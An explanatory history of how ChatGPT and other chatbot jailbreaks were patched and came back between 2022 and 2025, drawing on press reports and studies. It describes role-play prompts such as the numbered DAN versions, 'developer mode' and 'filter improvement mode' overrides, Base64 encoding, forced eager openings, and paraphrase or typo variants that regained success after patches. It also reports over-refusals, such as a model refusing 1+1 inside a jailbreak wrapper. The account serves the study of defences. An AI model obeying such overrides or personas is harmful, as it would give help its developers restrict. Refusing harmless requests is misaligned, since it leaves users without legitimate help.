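# How chatbot jailbreaks were patched and came back, 2022–2025

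## What a jailbreak is, what a patch is, and what it means for a patch to transfer

A jailbreak is an input written to make a chatbot give help that its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Users began looking for such inputs almost as soon as OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within a month, according to Science News Explores' *‘Jailbreaks’ bring out the evil side of chatbots*, someone had posted the role-play prompt known as DAN on Reddit. A patch is any change a developer makes in response to a known jailbreak, such as retraining the model, adding a filter or blocking one string of text.

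A patch that stops only the exact prompt the developer saw is worth little, since a user can change a few words and try again. A patch's value depends on patch transfer, the extent to which a patch made for one attack also stops others, including attacks the developer has not yet seen. The evidence on transfer runs from December 2022 to December 2026, and it is hard to interpret without knowing roughly how a chatbot comes to refuse requests.

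### How a chatbot learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns to predict text from a very large amount of writing. This first stage, called pretraining, gives the model broad abilities but no tendency to refuse requests, so developers train it to refuse some of them afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as a refusal to explain bomb-making, and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare different answers to a question, and developers train the model to give the kind of answer people preferred. Some developers have an AI system do part of the judging by following written principles.

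Together these methods make up refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. They change how the model behaves but leave its abilities intact, so a model that declines to explain something may still be able to explain it.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early systematic study, defines an attack as follows. The attacker wants an answer to a forbidden prompt P and submits a modified prompt P′ instead. The attack succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic response to P, and it fails if the model refuses. The study uses a third label for garbled or off-topic replies and does not grade answers for accuracy.

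Jailbreaks range from those that unlock a single request to those that unlock nearly all of them. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that rewrites any question so that the model answers as it would without restrictions. Someone who finds one can reuse it on new questions without having to search for another jailbreak.

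### Where a developer can intervene

The most thorough repair is to retrain the model. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that does this routinely. It adds jailbreaks to its training data when its monitoring catches them, people report them online, or testers submit them for a cash bounty, and it updates its models every 24 hours. A quicker repair is to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that the developer places before every conversation.

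The developer can also filter the model's inputs and outputs without changing the model itself. An input filter checks the user's message before the model answers, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The simplest filter looks for a blocked string, while a safety classifier is a separate model that blocks inputs or outputs it classifies as harmful. The developer can also act against the user. OpenAI told Fortune (2023) that it would warn or suspend users who kept submitting prompts that violated its policies, and might ban them. Large developers combine these measures. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists refusal training, monitoring classifiers and account-level enforcement, among others.

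Any of these safeguards can block a harmless request, which is called a false positive. The Frontier Model Forum warns that trying to patch every new vulnerability can leave a model declining legitimate medical questions. A chatbot that refused every request would have perfect patch transfer, so transfer means little unless false positives are also measured.

Someone outside the company usually sees only that a prompt worked one month and failed the next. The refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, told the two apart in systems they ran by counting the filter's fixed refusal message separately from the model's own refusals. The filter's share of the refusals was 0%, 41 to 45% or 99%, depending on which form of the request the filter received. A published results table would normally give only the total. An outsider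 does not know the fixed message, so they cannot easily repeat the count. With some services, an empty response can be a clue. *Harm or Humor* (2026) reports some of these, most notably from Google's Gemini models, and they pointed to a block outside the model.

Company announcements seldom explain why a jailbreak stopped working. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, called it opaque when and how OpenAI updated the models behind ChatGPT. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that eight of nine providers kept public release notes, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. Statistical tests like those in *You've Changed* (2025) can detect that a provider has altered a model, but they cannot explain why a particular behaviour changed. So when a jailbreak stops working, that is weak evidence that the provider patched it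 deliberately, and weaker evidence of what the patch was.

### Four levels of change

Suppose a public library has a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel. A reader discovers that it will do so when told to play a retired bookseller gossiping with an old friend. The library patches the chatbot, and the reader tries again.

| Level of change | What the reader sends after the patch |
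|---|---|
| Same text | The bookseller prompt again, word for word |
| Reworded text | The bookseller prompt with synonyms, a few typing errors and the sentences in another order |
| Same technique with a new text | A freshly written role-play, in which a stage director briefs the actor who plays the murderer |
| New technique | No role-play at all, but a run of innocent-looking questions about where each character is in the last chapter |

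Blocking the exact string stops a word-for-word repeat and probably nothing more. A classifier trained on the bookseller prompt and many paraphrases of it should catch the reworded version. The library would have to teach the chatbot something about role-play in general to stop the stage director. The run of small questions is even harder to stop, because each answer might pass separately through an output filter that could recognize every ending. When a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, the fix may work at one of these levels but not at the next.

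Patch transfer, which concerns different attacks on the same chatbot, is separate from attack transfer, in which an attack made for one model also works on another. If the bookseller prompt also works on the next town's library chatbot, the attack has transferred, whether or not the first library has patched its own chatbot. Attacks transfer unevenly. In tests by Wei and colleagues in 2023, a popular role-play prompt called AIM worked on 97% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Anthropic's Claude v1.3.

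### What a success rate can hide

Figures like these are attack success rates, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under the attack. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the name is misleading because the rate counts requests rather than attacks. Many studies allow several tries per request and record a success if any of them works. One study they examined compared a method that took 392 samples per request with another that took one. If each sample has a 1% chance of success, 392 samples give a 98% chance of at least one success.

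An attack's measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. Its success rate was 96.0% when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. On one of the three models tested, most of the final replies only translated the request back into English.

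An attack can work every time even when the average success rate across attacks is low. If a tester tries 50 attacks, and 49 always fail while one always succeeds, the average is 2%, but an attacker who knows which one to use succeeds every time. Wei and colleagues' results for Claude v1.3 partly resemble this. They tried 28 attacks on 32 harmful requests. The success rates they list average about 17%, and twelve of the attacks never succeeded, but every request had at least one attack that worked. The strongest single attack succeeded on 84% of the requests, so an attacker would have needed to vary the attack by request to succeed on all of them.

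Averages over single tries are similarly misleading. Nguyen and colleagues found that the open model Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests when each was asked once. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, half of the requests drew at least one reply that the stricter judge counted as harmful, though some of the model's output was incoherent.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

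A variant is an altered form of a known jailbreak. Suppose a patch stops a fraction c of the variants an attacker tries. If the tries are independent, the probability that n tries all fail is cⁿ, and the attacker needs an average of 1/(1 − c) tries to succeed.

If c = 0.90, ten tries all fail with probability 0.90¹⁰, so the patch holds about 35% of the time, and the attacker needs ten tries on average. If c = 0.99, the patch holds against 100 tries about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and the attacker needs 100 tries on average, ten times as many. That is a solid gain against a person typing prompts by hand but a modest one against a program that writes variants automatically. Account bans don't change c, but they make each further try harder.

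Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, because real attackers learn from their failures. In an adaptive attack, the attacker sees how the current defence responds and revises each attempt accordingly, so they will usually need fewer than 1/(1 − c) tries. Assuming independence can also underestimate how well a patch holds. If a patch has a 90% chance of covering the attacker's whole technique and a 10% chance of missing it entirely, c is 0.90 on average, but the patch holds 90% of the time whether the attacker tries ten rewordings or ten thousand.

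Another difficulty is that c varies with the type of attack, even for a single patch. It may be close to 1 for rewordings and close to 0 for new techniques, and a developer can measure it only on variants that somebody has already thought of.

### Two causes of failure

Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. The first, which they called competing objectives, is that training rewards a chatbot for following instructions and continuing text plausibly as well as for declining harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set these objectives against each other. In one family of attacks, the user tells the model to begin its reply with words of eager agreement. The model tends to comply because the instruction looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. When the researchers replaced the eager opening with a plain greeting, the success rate on GPT-4 fell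 from 22% to 6%, as one would expect from their explanation.

The second cause is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than refusal training does, so a model can understand requests in forms it has never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example was Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 answered 34% of the harmful requests in an attack that used Base64, while the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it could not understand the input.

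If a jailbreak works because the model's objectives conflict, a patch for one prompt blocks only one way of triggering that conflict, so new prompts that use the same technique should keep appearing. Wei and colleagues noted that the same principles worked on GPT-4 as on the older GPT-3, although particular prompts needed changes. Training the model more heavily to refuse would shift the balance toward refusal, but the model would probably also refuse more harmless requests.

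If jailbreaks work because safety training covers too few kinds of input, a patch should work well on the kinds it adds and poorly on others, and every new ability of the model adds more for the developer to cover. Filters have the same weakness, since a classifier cannot flag a request written in an encoding it cannot decode. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) likewise attributes classifiers' trouble with new jailbreaks to limited training data.

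Both explanations remain hypotheses. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they could confirm their account only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

Claude v1.3 was an early test of the coverage prediction. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play, which would explain why AIM never worked on it. This looks like transfer to the third level, since Claude also refused role-plays that were written differently. However, one role-play prompt that added a staged rant about content rules still succeeded on 9% of requests. The training also went too far, as Claude refused even a harmless control request when it was written as a role-play. The training gave no general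 protection against other kinds of attack.

Combinations of techniques are hard to place on the four-level scale, because a combination can be new even when each technique in it is known. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists individually can succeed when combined, which the 2023 results for Claude v1.3 had already suggested. Used alone, the eager opening succeeded on 0% of the 32 requests, a ban on the usual refusal phrases on 16%, and Base64 on 38%. A prompt combining all three succeeded on 66%.

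## Role-play prompts and the first patches, December 2022 to mid-2023

Users found the first jailbreaks for ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a roundup from December 2022, collected examples from Twitter. Some users asked the chatbot to play a role, or hid a forbidden request inside a story or a poem. Others told it that it was in "filter improvement mode" and should answer forbidden questions without objecting. But ChatGPT refused one user who claimed to need forbidden information for an accurate novel. According to the roundup, there were signs that OpenAI was already adding safeguards.

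On December 4, ChatGPT would switch to an unsafe mode if a user simply told it to. A day later it refused, replying that it had only its default mode, but the longer filter-improvement prompt still worked. If OpenAI had patched the short request, the patch did not cover the longer version of the same idea. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few tries, and ChatGPT does not always answer the same prompt the same way.

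The roundup drew the sweeping conclusion that someone will find a way to use any ability a model has, no matter how much developers tune its output. The next six months provided a test of a narrower claim, that patching one role-play prompt does little to stop the next one.

### The numbered versions of DAN

The best known of these prompts was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits it to Walker, a 22-year-old college student who gave only his first name and posted on Reddit as walkerspider. He had seen other users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl", and he experimented until he found a persona that answered questions ChatGPT normally declined. *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in the internet culture encyclopedia Know Your Meme, instead credits a user called Seabout with the first guide to creating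 a DAN.

The dates before February 2023 rely on what users reported on Reddit. Press reports from the same week, including one by Vice, also cover DAN 5.0. None of these accounts describes a DAN 4.0.

| Version | Date | What changed | Refusal it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 1.0 | December 15, 2022 (users' word) | A persona with no rules, a double answer, and an order to stay in character | ChatGPT's usual statements that it could not do something |
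| DAN 2.0 | December 16, 2022 (users' word) | New wording | Unspecified problems with DAN 1.0 |
| DAN 2.5 | No date given | No words such as "inappropriate" in the prompt | ChatGPT dropped the persona when the prompt contained such words |
| DAN 3.0 | January 9, 2023 (users' word) | Probably harsher commands, as in each new version | Not recorded |
| DAN 5.0 | February 4, 2023 (press) | An order to become DAN instead of pretending, and a penalty for refusing | ChatGPT refused even when told to "pretend" |

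DAN 1.0 went against ChatGPT's training. Jan Leike, the leader of OpenAI's alignment team, said in an interview for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the chatbot should not assume an identity it doesn't have or claim abilities it lacks, and that it has to write a refusal when a user asks for something it is not supposed to do. The DAN prompt gave it another identity, told it to pretend it could do things such as browse the internet, and forbade it to reply that it could not do something.

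Some versions of the DAN prompt had ChatGPT answer first as itself and then as DAN, which allowed a refusal in the first answer instead of trying to suppress it. When reporters for CNBC's *ChatGPT's 'jailbreak' tries to make the A.I. break its own rules* (2023) asked for three reasons why Donald Trump was a positive role model, ChatGPT declined as itself and then praised Trump's record as DAN. The DAN 5.0 text that Gorrell printed in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt* called for only DAN's answer. People who reported that "DAN" worked or failed may therefore have been testing different prompts.

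A user called SessionGloomy invented the penalty in DAN 5.0. The prompt gave ChatGPT 35 tokens, meaning points in a game, and took away four for each refusal. The ninth refusal would use them up, and ChatGPT would then "cease to exist". Users had no way to carry out this threat. The Washington Post's explanation, based on an interview with the computer scientist Luis Ceze, was that a language model produces likely text, and a likely reply to a death threat is frightened and compliant. That fits the idea of competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed later that year. However, the early testers did not compare the prompt with and without the tokens, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed.

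Reports of how well DAN 5.0 worked conflicted from the start. SessionGloomy and many others posted successes. Two days after the prompt appeared, CNBC got DAN to write a violent haiku, but ChatGPT refused to make it more violent, and the reporters concluded that the method worked "sporadically at best". Gorrell got ChatGPT to take on the persona but could not get it to help him steal candy from a gas station. He estimated that twice as many Reddit comments reported failure as success.

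Vice had a similar experience when ChatGPT agreed to play DAN but then declined to say the worst word it knew "even as DAN". ChatGPT could evidently adopt the persona without giving forbidden help, so a screenshot of it speaking as DAN proved only that it had adopted the persona. The help could also be worthless. A later version called DAN Heavy could pose as a Russian hacker, but the apparent malware it wrote was nonsense, according to Pero in *Meet the Jailbreakers Hypnotizing ChatGPT Into Bomb-Building*.

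### What OpenAI changed

Some users found within days that Walker's prompt no longer worked. According to The Washington Post, ChatGPT began to refuse certain questions, including some about covid-19, even while playing DAN, and reminders to stay in character made no difference. Other users then reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted it as the next numbered version. CNBC reported that the ChatGPT forum on Reddit had nearly 200,000 members, all of whom could use a working prompt once one member had posted it.

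By February 6, 2023, forum members were asking whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to ignore the name "DAN" and whether they should pick another. Users had personas with other names, including PACO and Based. On February 7, they posted DAN 6.0 and a simplified version called SAM. Vice reported that OpenAI appeared to have added more filters by then. If OpenAI had targeted the name, a new name would have been enough to get past the patch.

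OpenAI confirmed none of this at the time. It declined to comment to The Washington Post and Vice, and did not immediately reply to CNBC. Its *ChatGPT release notes* list improvements to the model on December 15, January 9 and January 30, and mention factuality and mathematics but not jailbreaks. OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating the model every week. If it kept to that schedule, the notes left out most of the updates.

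In the December 15 entry, OpenAI wrote that users would find ChatGPT "less likely to refuse to answer questions". Know Your Meme dates the first DAN guide to the same day, so some of DAN 1.0's early success may have come from this general loosening and not from the prompt. ChatGPT may have become harder to jailbreak afterwards. Learn Prompting, an online guide, said on February 4 that older versions had been more susceptible to the jailbreaks the guide listed than the January 30 version then in use.

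OpenAI staff gave Heaven a fuller account in March 2023. After the launch, they had gone through the worst outputs users had found, many of them from jailbreaks. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and users had reported others privately. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said the company added the jailbreaks it found to its training and testing data for use in a future model.

She did not say whether OpenAI tested its patches on different prompts from the ones it used in training. If it did not, its tests could show only that a patch worked on the prompts used to train it.

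OpenAI researchers were also using adversarial training, which Heaven described as a contest between chatbots. One chatbot writes text intended to make another break its rules. The researchers add successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, in the hope that ChatGPT learns to ignore attacks of that kind. This method could in principle cover more attacks than copying prompts from Reddit, because the attacking chatbot can write role-plays that no user has posted yet, but it cannot teach ChatGPT to resist a technique the attacker never comes up with.

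Heaven's article gives no figures on how well adversarial training worked. Leike was very optimistic that the training could make jailbreaking much harder, but was not sure the problem would ever go away entirely. Agarwal conceded that it was still "quite easy" to write prompts that got past ChatGPT's refusals.

### Other personas and the arrival of GPT-4

By the spring of 2023, DAN was one of many families of jailbreak prompts. An older prompt called Ranti told ChatGPT to lecture on OpenAI's content policies before giving the forbidden answer, much as the double answer did. Pero described prompts based on a *Star Wars* mind trick, and others that gave the chatbot an invented psychological condition that reversed the emotional tone of its replies. SessionGloomy told Pero that jailbreaking was a response to excessive censorship. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast interview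 that people would have less need for jailbreaks once OpenAI had worked out how to give them more control over the model.

Many of these prompts appeared on Jailbreak Chat, a website that the computer science student Alex Albert created in early 2023. Visitors could add prompts and vote them up or down according to how well they worked. Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts*, tried one of the site's prompts, which cast the chatbot as an evil confidant. The prompt got lock-picking instructions from the original model behind ChatGPT but worked only occasionally on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released to paying subscribers on March 14.

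Albert told Metz about TranslatorBot, a long prompt that cast GPT-4 as a translator and could get it to give instructions for making a firebomb. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company was considering a bounty program for people who reported weaknesses, which would have given it more examples to train on.

### Seventy-eight prompts in one experiment

The evidence up to this point consists of forum posts and single attempts by reporters. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examined 78 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, dating from February 11 to April 27, 2023, and sorted them by how they worked. All but two used some form of pretending, such as a persona or a supposed research experiment.

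One of the two exceptions invoked a "developer mode" in which ChatGPT was to ignore OpenAI's content policies. It resembles the filter-improvement mode from release day. It needs no character, so a patch that trained ChatGPT to resist persona prompts would not necessarily stop it. The other disguised the request as a puzzle about a computer program's output.

The researchers then wrote five questions for each of eight uses that OpenAI's policies prohibited. They combined every prompt with all 40 questions and ran each combination five times each on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, for a total of 31,200 queries. They judged the replies by hand.

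Two of the eight categories turned out to have no working restrictions. ChatGPT answered every question about political campaigning and about government decisions in areas such as policing, whether or not the question came with a jailbreak. These categories inflate every average in the study, and taking them out changes the picture:

| Model and condition | All eight categories | Six restricted categories |
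|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no jailbreak | 29.0% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, with jailbreak | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with jailbreak | 87.2% | 82.9% |

The study's text gives 87.2% as the rate for GPT-4, but its tables show that figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models differed most in a category covering hate, harassment and self-harm, where the success rate fell from 73% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 45% on GPT-4.

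Liu and colleagues suggested that GPT-4 resisted more because it understood the meaning of its output better. Another possible explanation is that users had written and voted on many of the prompts while GPT-3.5 was the only model available. A prompt that users have adjusted to one model may work less well on another, even if the new model is no better defended. Still, two thirds of the restricted requests got through on GPT-4, which OpenAI had introduced as more restrictive.

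### Did OpenAI block the older DANs?

The collection included four versions of DAN, and the newest succeeded most often. Each version was tried 200 times, which is the number for a single model, though the study does not identify the model. The last column leaves out 50 of each version's successes because they came from the two unrestricted categories, where every kind of prompt always succeeded, and so don't show whether DAN bypassed a restriction.

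| Version | Date in the study | Successes in 200 tries | Successes in 150 restricted tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN 5.0 | February 25, 2023 | 93 | 43 (29%) |
| DAN 7.0 | February 25, 2023 | 196 | 146 (97%) |
| DAN 8.6 | February 25, 2023 | 197 | 147 (98%) |
| DAN 9.0 | March 6, 2023 | 200 | 150 (100%) |

Liu and colleagues concluded that older versions did worse because OpenAI had gradually noticed and started to ban them, which forced users to write new ones. This is plausible, because DAN 5.0 had drawn more press attention than any other version and OpenAI said it was training on the jailbreaks it found.

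The experiment cannot show that DAN 5.0 became less effective, because it tested all four versions in the same study and there is no earlier measurement of DAN 5.0 to compare with. DAN 5.0 may never have worked well. CNBC and Gorrell both had trouble with it in February, and CNBC's test came only two days after SessionGloomy posted it.

The later versions could also have been better prompts. The people who wrote them could see what had failed before and were unlikely to post a new version that did worse, and visitors to Jailbreak Chat voted for what worked. So the newest version should work best even if OpenAI changes nothing.

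The dates don't support the blocking explanation either. The study lists DAN 5.0 under February 25, three weeks after the press first reported it, so its dates may be when the prompts appeared on Jailbreak Chat. If the dates are correct, DAN 5.0 and DAN 7.0 are equally old, and age cannot explain why DAN 5.0 succeeded on 29% of the restricted tries and DAN 7.0 on 97%. If DAN 5.0 is three weeks older, OpenAI had more time to respond to it, but the company had also had two months to respond to DAN 7.0 by the time the researchers finished collecting prompts.

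Separating the explanations requires running the same prompt on models from before and after the supposed patch, which researchers later did with old prompts and dated model snapshots. Under either explanation, the 2023 result does not show that a patch against one prompt also stopped similar ones. If OpenAI did block DAN 5.0, the patch barely affected DAN 7.0, a close relative; otherwise, DAN 5.0's low score is not evidence of a patch.

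### How far the patches reached, and persona prompts since

As far as anyone outside OpenAI could tell, the early patches blocked known jailbreak prompts and some rewordings of them. The failure of prompts that asked ChatGPT to "pretend" suggests that one patch may have covered a common phrasing rather than a single prompt. None of the patches ended role-play jailbreaks, and a newly written prompt would get around the restrictions within days or weeks.

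Models have become harder to jailbreak since then. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates were lower on newer models, most clearly when comparing models from the same family. Larger models were sometimes more vulnerable, because they were better at carrying out elaborate instructions.

Prompts of the kind that users shared in 2023 still work on some small models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested 73 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, research papers and similar sources on small models that anyone can download. Excluding timeouts, the prompts succeeded in 92% of runs on Gemma 3 (1 billion parameters), 69% on Llama 3.2 (3 billion) and 15% on Qwen 3 (1.7 billion). Of these three, the most resistant model was the middle one in size, so the difference probably comes from how the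 developers trained them.

DAN had not disappeared by late 2025. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analysed attack conversations and found that role-play, usually involving a pretend AI, was the most common ingredient of combined attacks. With one unusually easy task excluded, DAN-style combinations succeeded 31.8% of the time, more often than any other combination.

Fixed methods of disguising a request now rarely work against the strongest commercial models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried a family of ready-made disguises roughly 50,000 times on each of two Claude models, and confirmed 17 harmful answers from Fable 5 (0.04%) and 80 from Opus 4.8 (0.17%). Persuasive messages sent once, with no chance to adjust them, succeeded more often, at 0.42% on Fable 5 and 3.00% on Opus 4.8. The disguises were not specifically personas, but a DAN prompt copied from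 a forum is also reused without changes.

A known jailbreak can even make a chatbot less likely to give an unsafe answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that attacks raised the overall share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65% across the systems it tested. But the share was lower with the attacks for three systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, perhaps because familiar jailbreak wording now makes a refusal more likely.

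## Old prompts tested on new versions of ChatGPT, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI's API, the interface that programmers use, offered snapshots, which are dated versions of a model that don't change. Researchers could therefore test the same jailbreak before and after an update. GPT-3.5, one of the two models behind ChatGPT at the time, had snapshots from March, June and November 2023. Several research groups tried old jailbreaks on them.

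### How jailbreaks spread during 2023

The largest of these tests is in *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers first collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks.

Most of the people who posted jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, and one Discord user refined and shared 36 jailbreaks in 250 days.

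The researchers then measured how similar each pair of jailbreaks was in wording and used a clustering program to sort them into 131 families. About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these lasted 42 days on average. The 11 largest lasted 208 days on average and appeared on seven of the sources. Because the sorting relied on spelling rather than meaning, two role-plays written independently would usually end up in different families. A patch that stops several families therefore blocks more than rewordings of one text.

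A new family of prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family, which the researchers called Anarchy, spread much more slowly. It began on Discord, where users asked each other not to repost it in public so that it would escape detection. It took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The family that contained the original DAN prompt stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI had patched it.

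Jailbreaks were also getting longer. They averaged 555 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. The average peaked in June, September and November 2023, the same months in which OpenAI updated ChatGPT. Users may have been adding text to get past new defences, but the evidence for this is weak. Longer jailbreaks did not work significantly better than short ones. From September on, most jailbreaks also came from websites instead of Reddit and Discord, which could have changed the average length by itself.

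### The drop in November 2023

For the main test, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They paired each of these 55 prompts with each of 390 questions from 13 categories that OpenAI's policies prohibited, and submitted each pair five times, producing 107,250 replies per model. Another language model, ChatGLM, judged whether each reply answered the question. The researchers also tested 129 prompts from the smaller families.

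| GPT-3.5 snapshot | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The old prompts worked about as often on the June snapshot as on the March one, although OpenAI staff had said in March that they were adding jailbreaks to the training data for a future model. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days. These results do not rule out extra filters on the ChatGPT website, which the API would not necessarily share.

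In November, 39 of the 55 old prompts from large families succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the ones that had worked best before.

The success rate without a jailbreak looks high because GPT-3.5 barely restricted some of the 13 categories. For example, it answered 97% of the plain questions about political lobbying. In the six categories that it mostly refused (illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm, fraud and privacy violations), the March snapshot answered about 9% of questions without a jailbreak and 60% with one.

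The plain questions also work as a control. GPT-3.5 answered 41% to 42% of them in all three snapshots, so the November version's increase in refusals was specific to jailbreaks. With that version, a user was four times as likely to get an answer by asking directly as by using a jailbreak.

### Refusing to add 1 and 1

Shen and colleagues next put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, into the jailbreaks that no longer worked. The November snapshot still refused. A model that had learned to ignore the role-play and judge only the question would have answered, so the refusal must have depended on the wrapper, the reusable text around the question.

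The researchers suspected that OpenAI had added a safeguard without announcing it, but they could not tell what kind. A filter that compared incoming prompts with known jailbreaks would produce this result, and so would training the model to refuse anything resembling them.

Refusing to do a sum is a false positive, though few people use jailbreak prompts for arithmetic. False positives would be a more serious problem for people who use ChatGPT for games and stories, because most of the jailbreaks were close in meaning to ordinary prompts that also ask the chatbot to play a character. The 1 + 1 test doesn't measure how often the November snapshot refused those ordinary prompts. A good safety score wouldn't show this either. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model can score 99.3 for safety while refusing one in three harmless requests.

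Blocking the wrapper stopped far more of these jailbreaks than looking for harmful content did. Shen and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 with three ready-made filters that judge whether the question or the reply is harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate by 9 percentage points, and the other two by 3 and 2 points. The November change lowered it by 57 points. A defence that recognizes wrappers must also recognize slightly altered ones, and the researchers tested that too.

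### Reworded prompts

The researchers altered the 55 prompts in several ways and ran them again on the November snapshot. A program translated the prompts into Chinese and back, a language model paraphrased them using two different instructions, and another program added random typos.

| Change to the prompt | Average success | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| Translated into Chinese and back | 34.4% | 60.0% |
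| Paraphrased, first instruction | 37.6% | 68.7% |
| Paraphrased, second instruction | 35.9% | 71.4% |
| Typing errors, 1% | 26.9% | 51.7% |
| Typing errors, 5% | 38.8% | 77.8% |
| Typing errors, 10% | 27.9% | 85.7% |

Finding an altered version that beat the original prompt took fewer than ten tries on average, and two or three for the best prompts. Typing errors add no new trick to a jailbreak, so their effect is good evidence that the safeguard relied partly on exact wording. With 10% errors, the best prompt improved but the average fell again, perhaps because the errors left some prompts too garbled for GPT-3.5 to follow.

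The patch also partly blocked reworded prompts. The most successful alteration raised the average success rate to 38.8%, about halfway back to June's 67.1% and still slightly below the rate for plain questions. A user who altered one prompt once would often have failed, but one who tried ten versions, or started from the best prompt, would have regained most of the old success rate.

### Jailbreaks that few people knew

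The patch covered many jailbreak prompts that had barely circulated, as well as the famous ones. The average success rate of the 129 prompts from small families fell by about 74% between June and November, compared with 85% for the large families.

There are two possible explanations for this. OpenAI may have collected the obscure prompts too, since many were on public websites, in which case the patch needed to transfer very little. Or the patch may have picked up features that many jailbreaks share, such as a persona without rules and a ban on refusing, which would be transfer to the third level, where the technique is the same and the text is new.

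Posting dates could help distinguish between these explanations. In five of the 11 large families, the latest prompt appeared after November 6, so OpenAI could not have copied that post before the snapshot. But the published averages combine these prompts with the older ones, and some of the late posts may have been light revisions of earlier prompts.

Three of the 129 prompts (2%) still worked more than 80% of the time on the November snapshot, so the patch would have made little difference to a user who had one of them. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing website. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI would have trouble finding and blocking every jailbreak, and proposed that researchers collect and test new ones regularly.

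### Fixed prompts and freshly written ones

*All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) used the same three snapshots and the same 390 questions to compare old jailbreaks with an automated attack. The attack has the target model rephrase a forbidden question in milder terms, and tries up to 25 versions. It uses no persona or wrapper. For the old jailbreaks, Takemoto tried each question with 24 of the prompts that Shen and colleagues had collected, and counted a success if any worked.

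The old prompts' success rate fell from 77.2% in March to 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November, while the automated attack's stayed above 80%. The gap was much wider in the six categories of questions that GPT-3.5 mostly refused. In those categories, the November snapshot answered about 5% of the questions without an attack, 14% with the old jailbreaks and 74% with the automated attack.

On the four-level scale, this attack is a new technique, and whatever OpenAI had done about wrappers did not affect it. The comparison favours the new attack, which could adjust to each snapshot while the old prompts could not. A milder question may also draw a milder answer, so some of the successful answers were perhaps less harmful than what the original question asked for.

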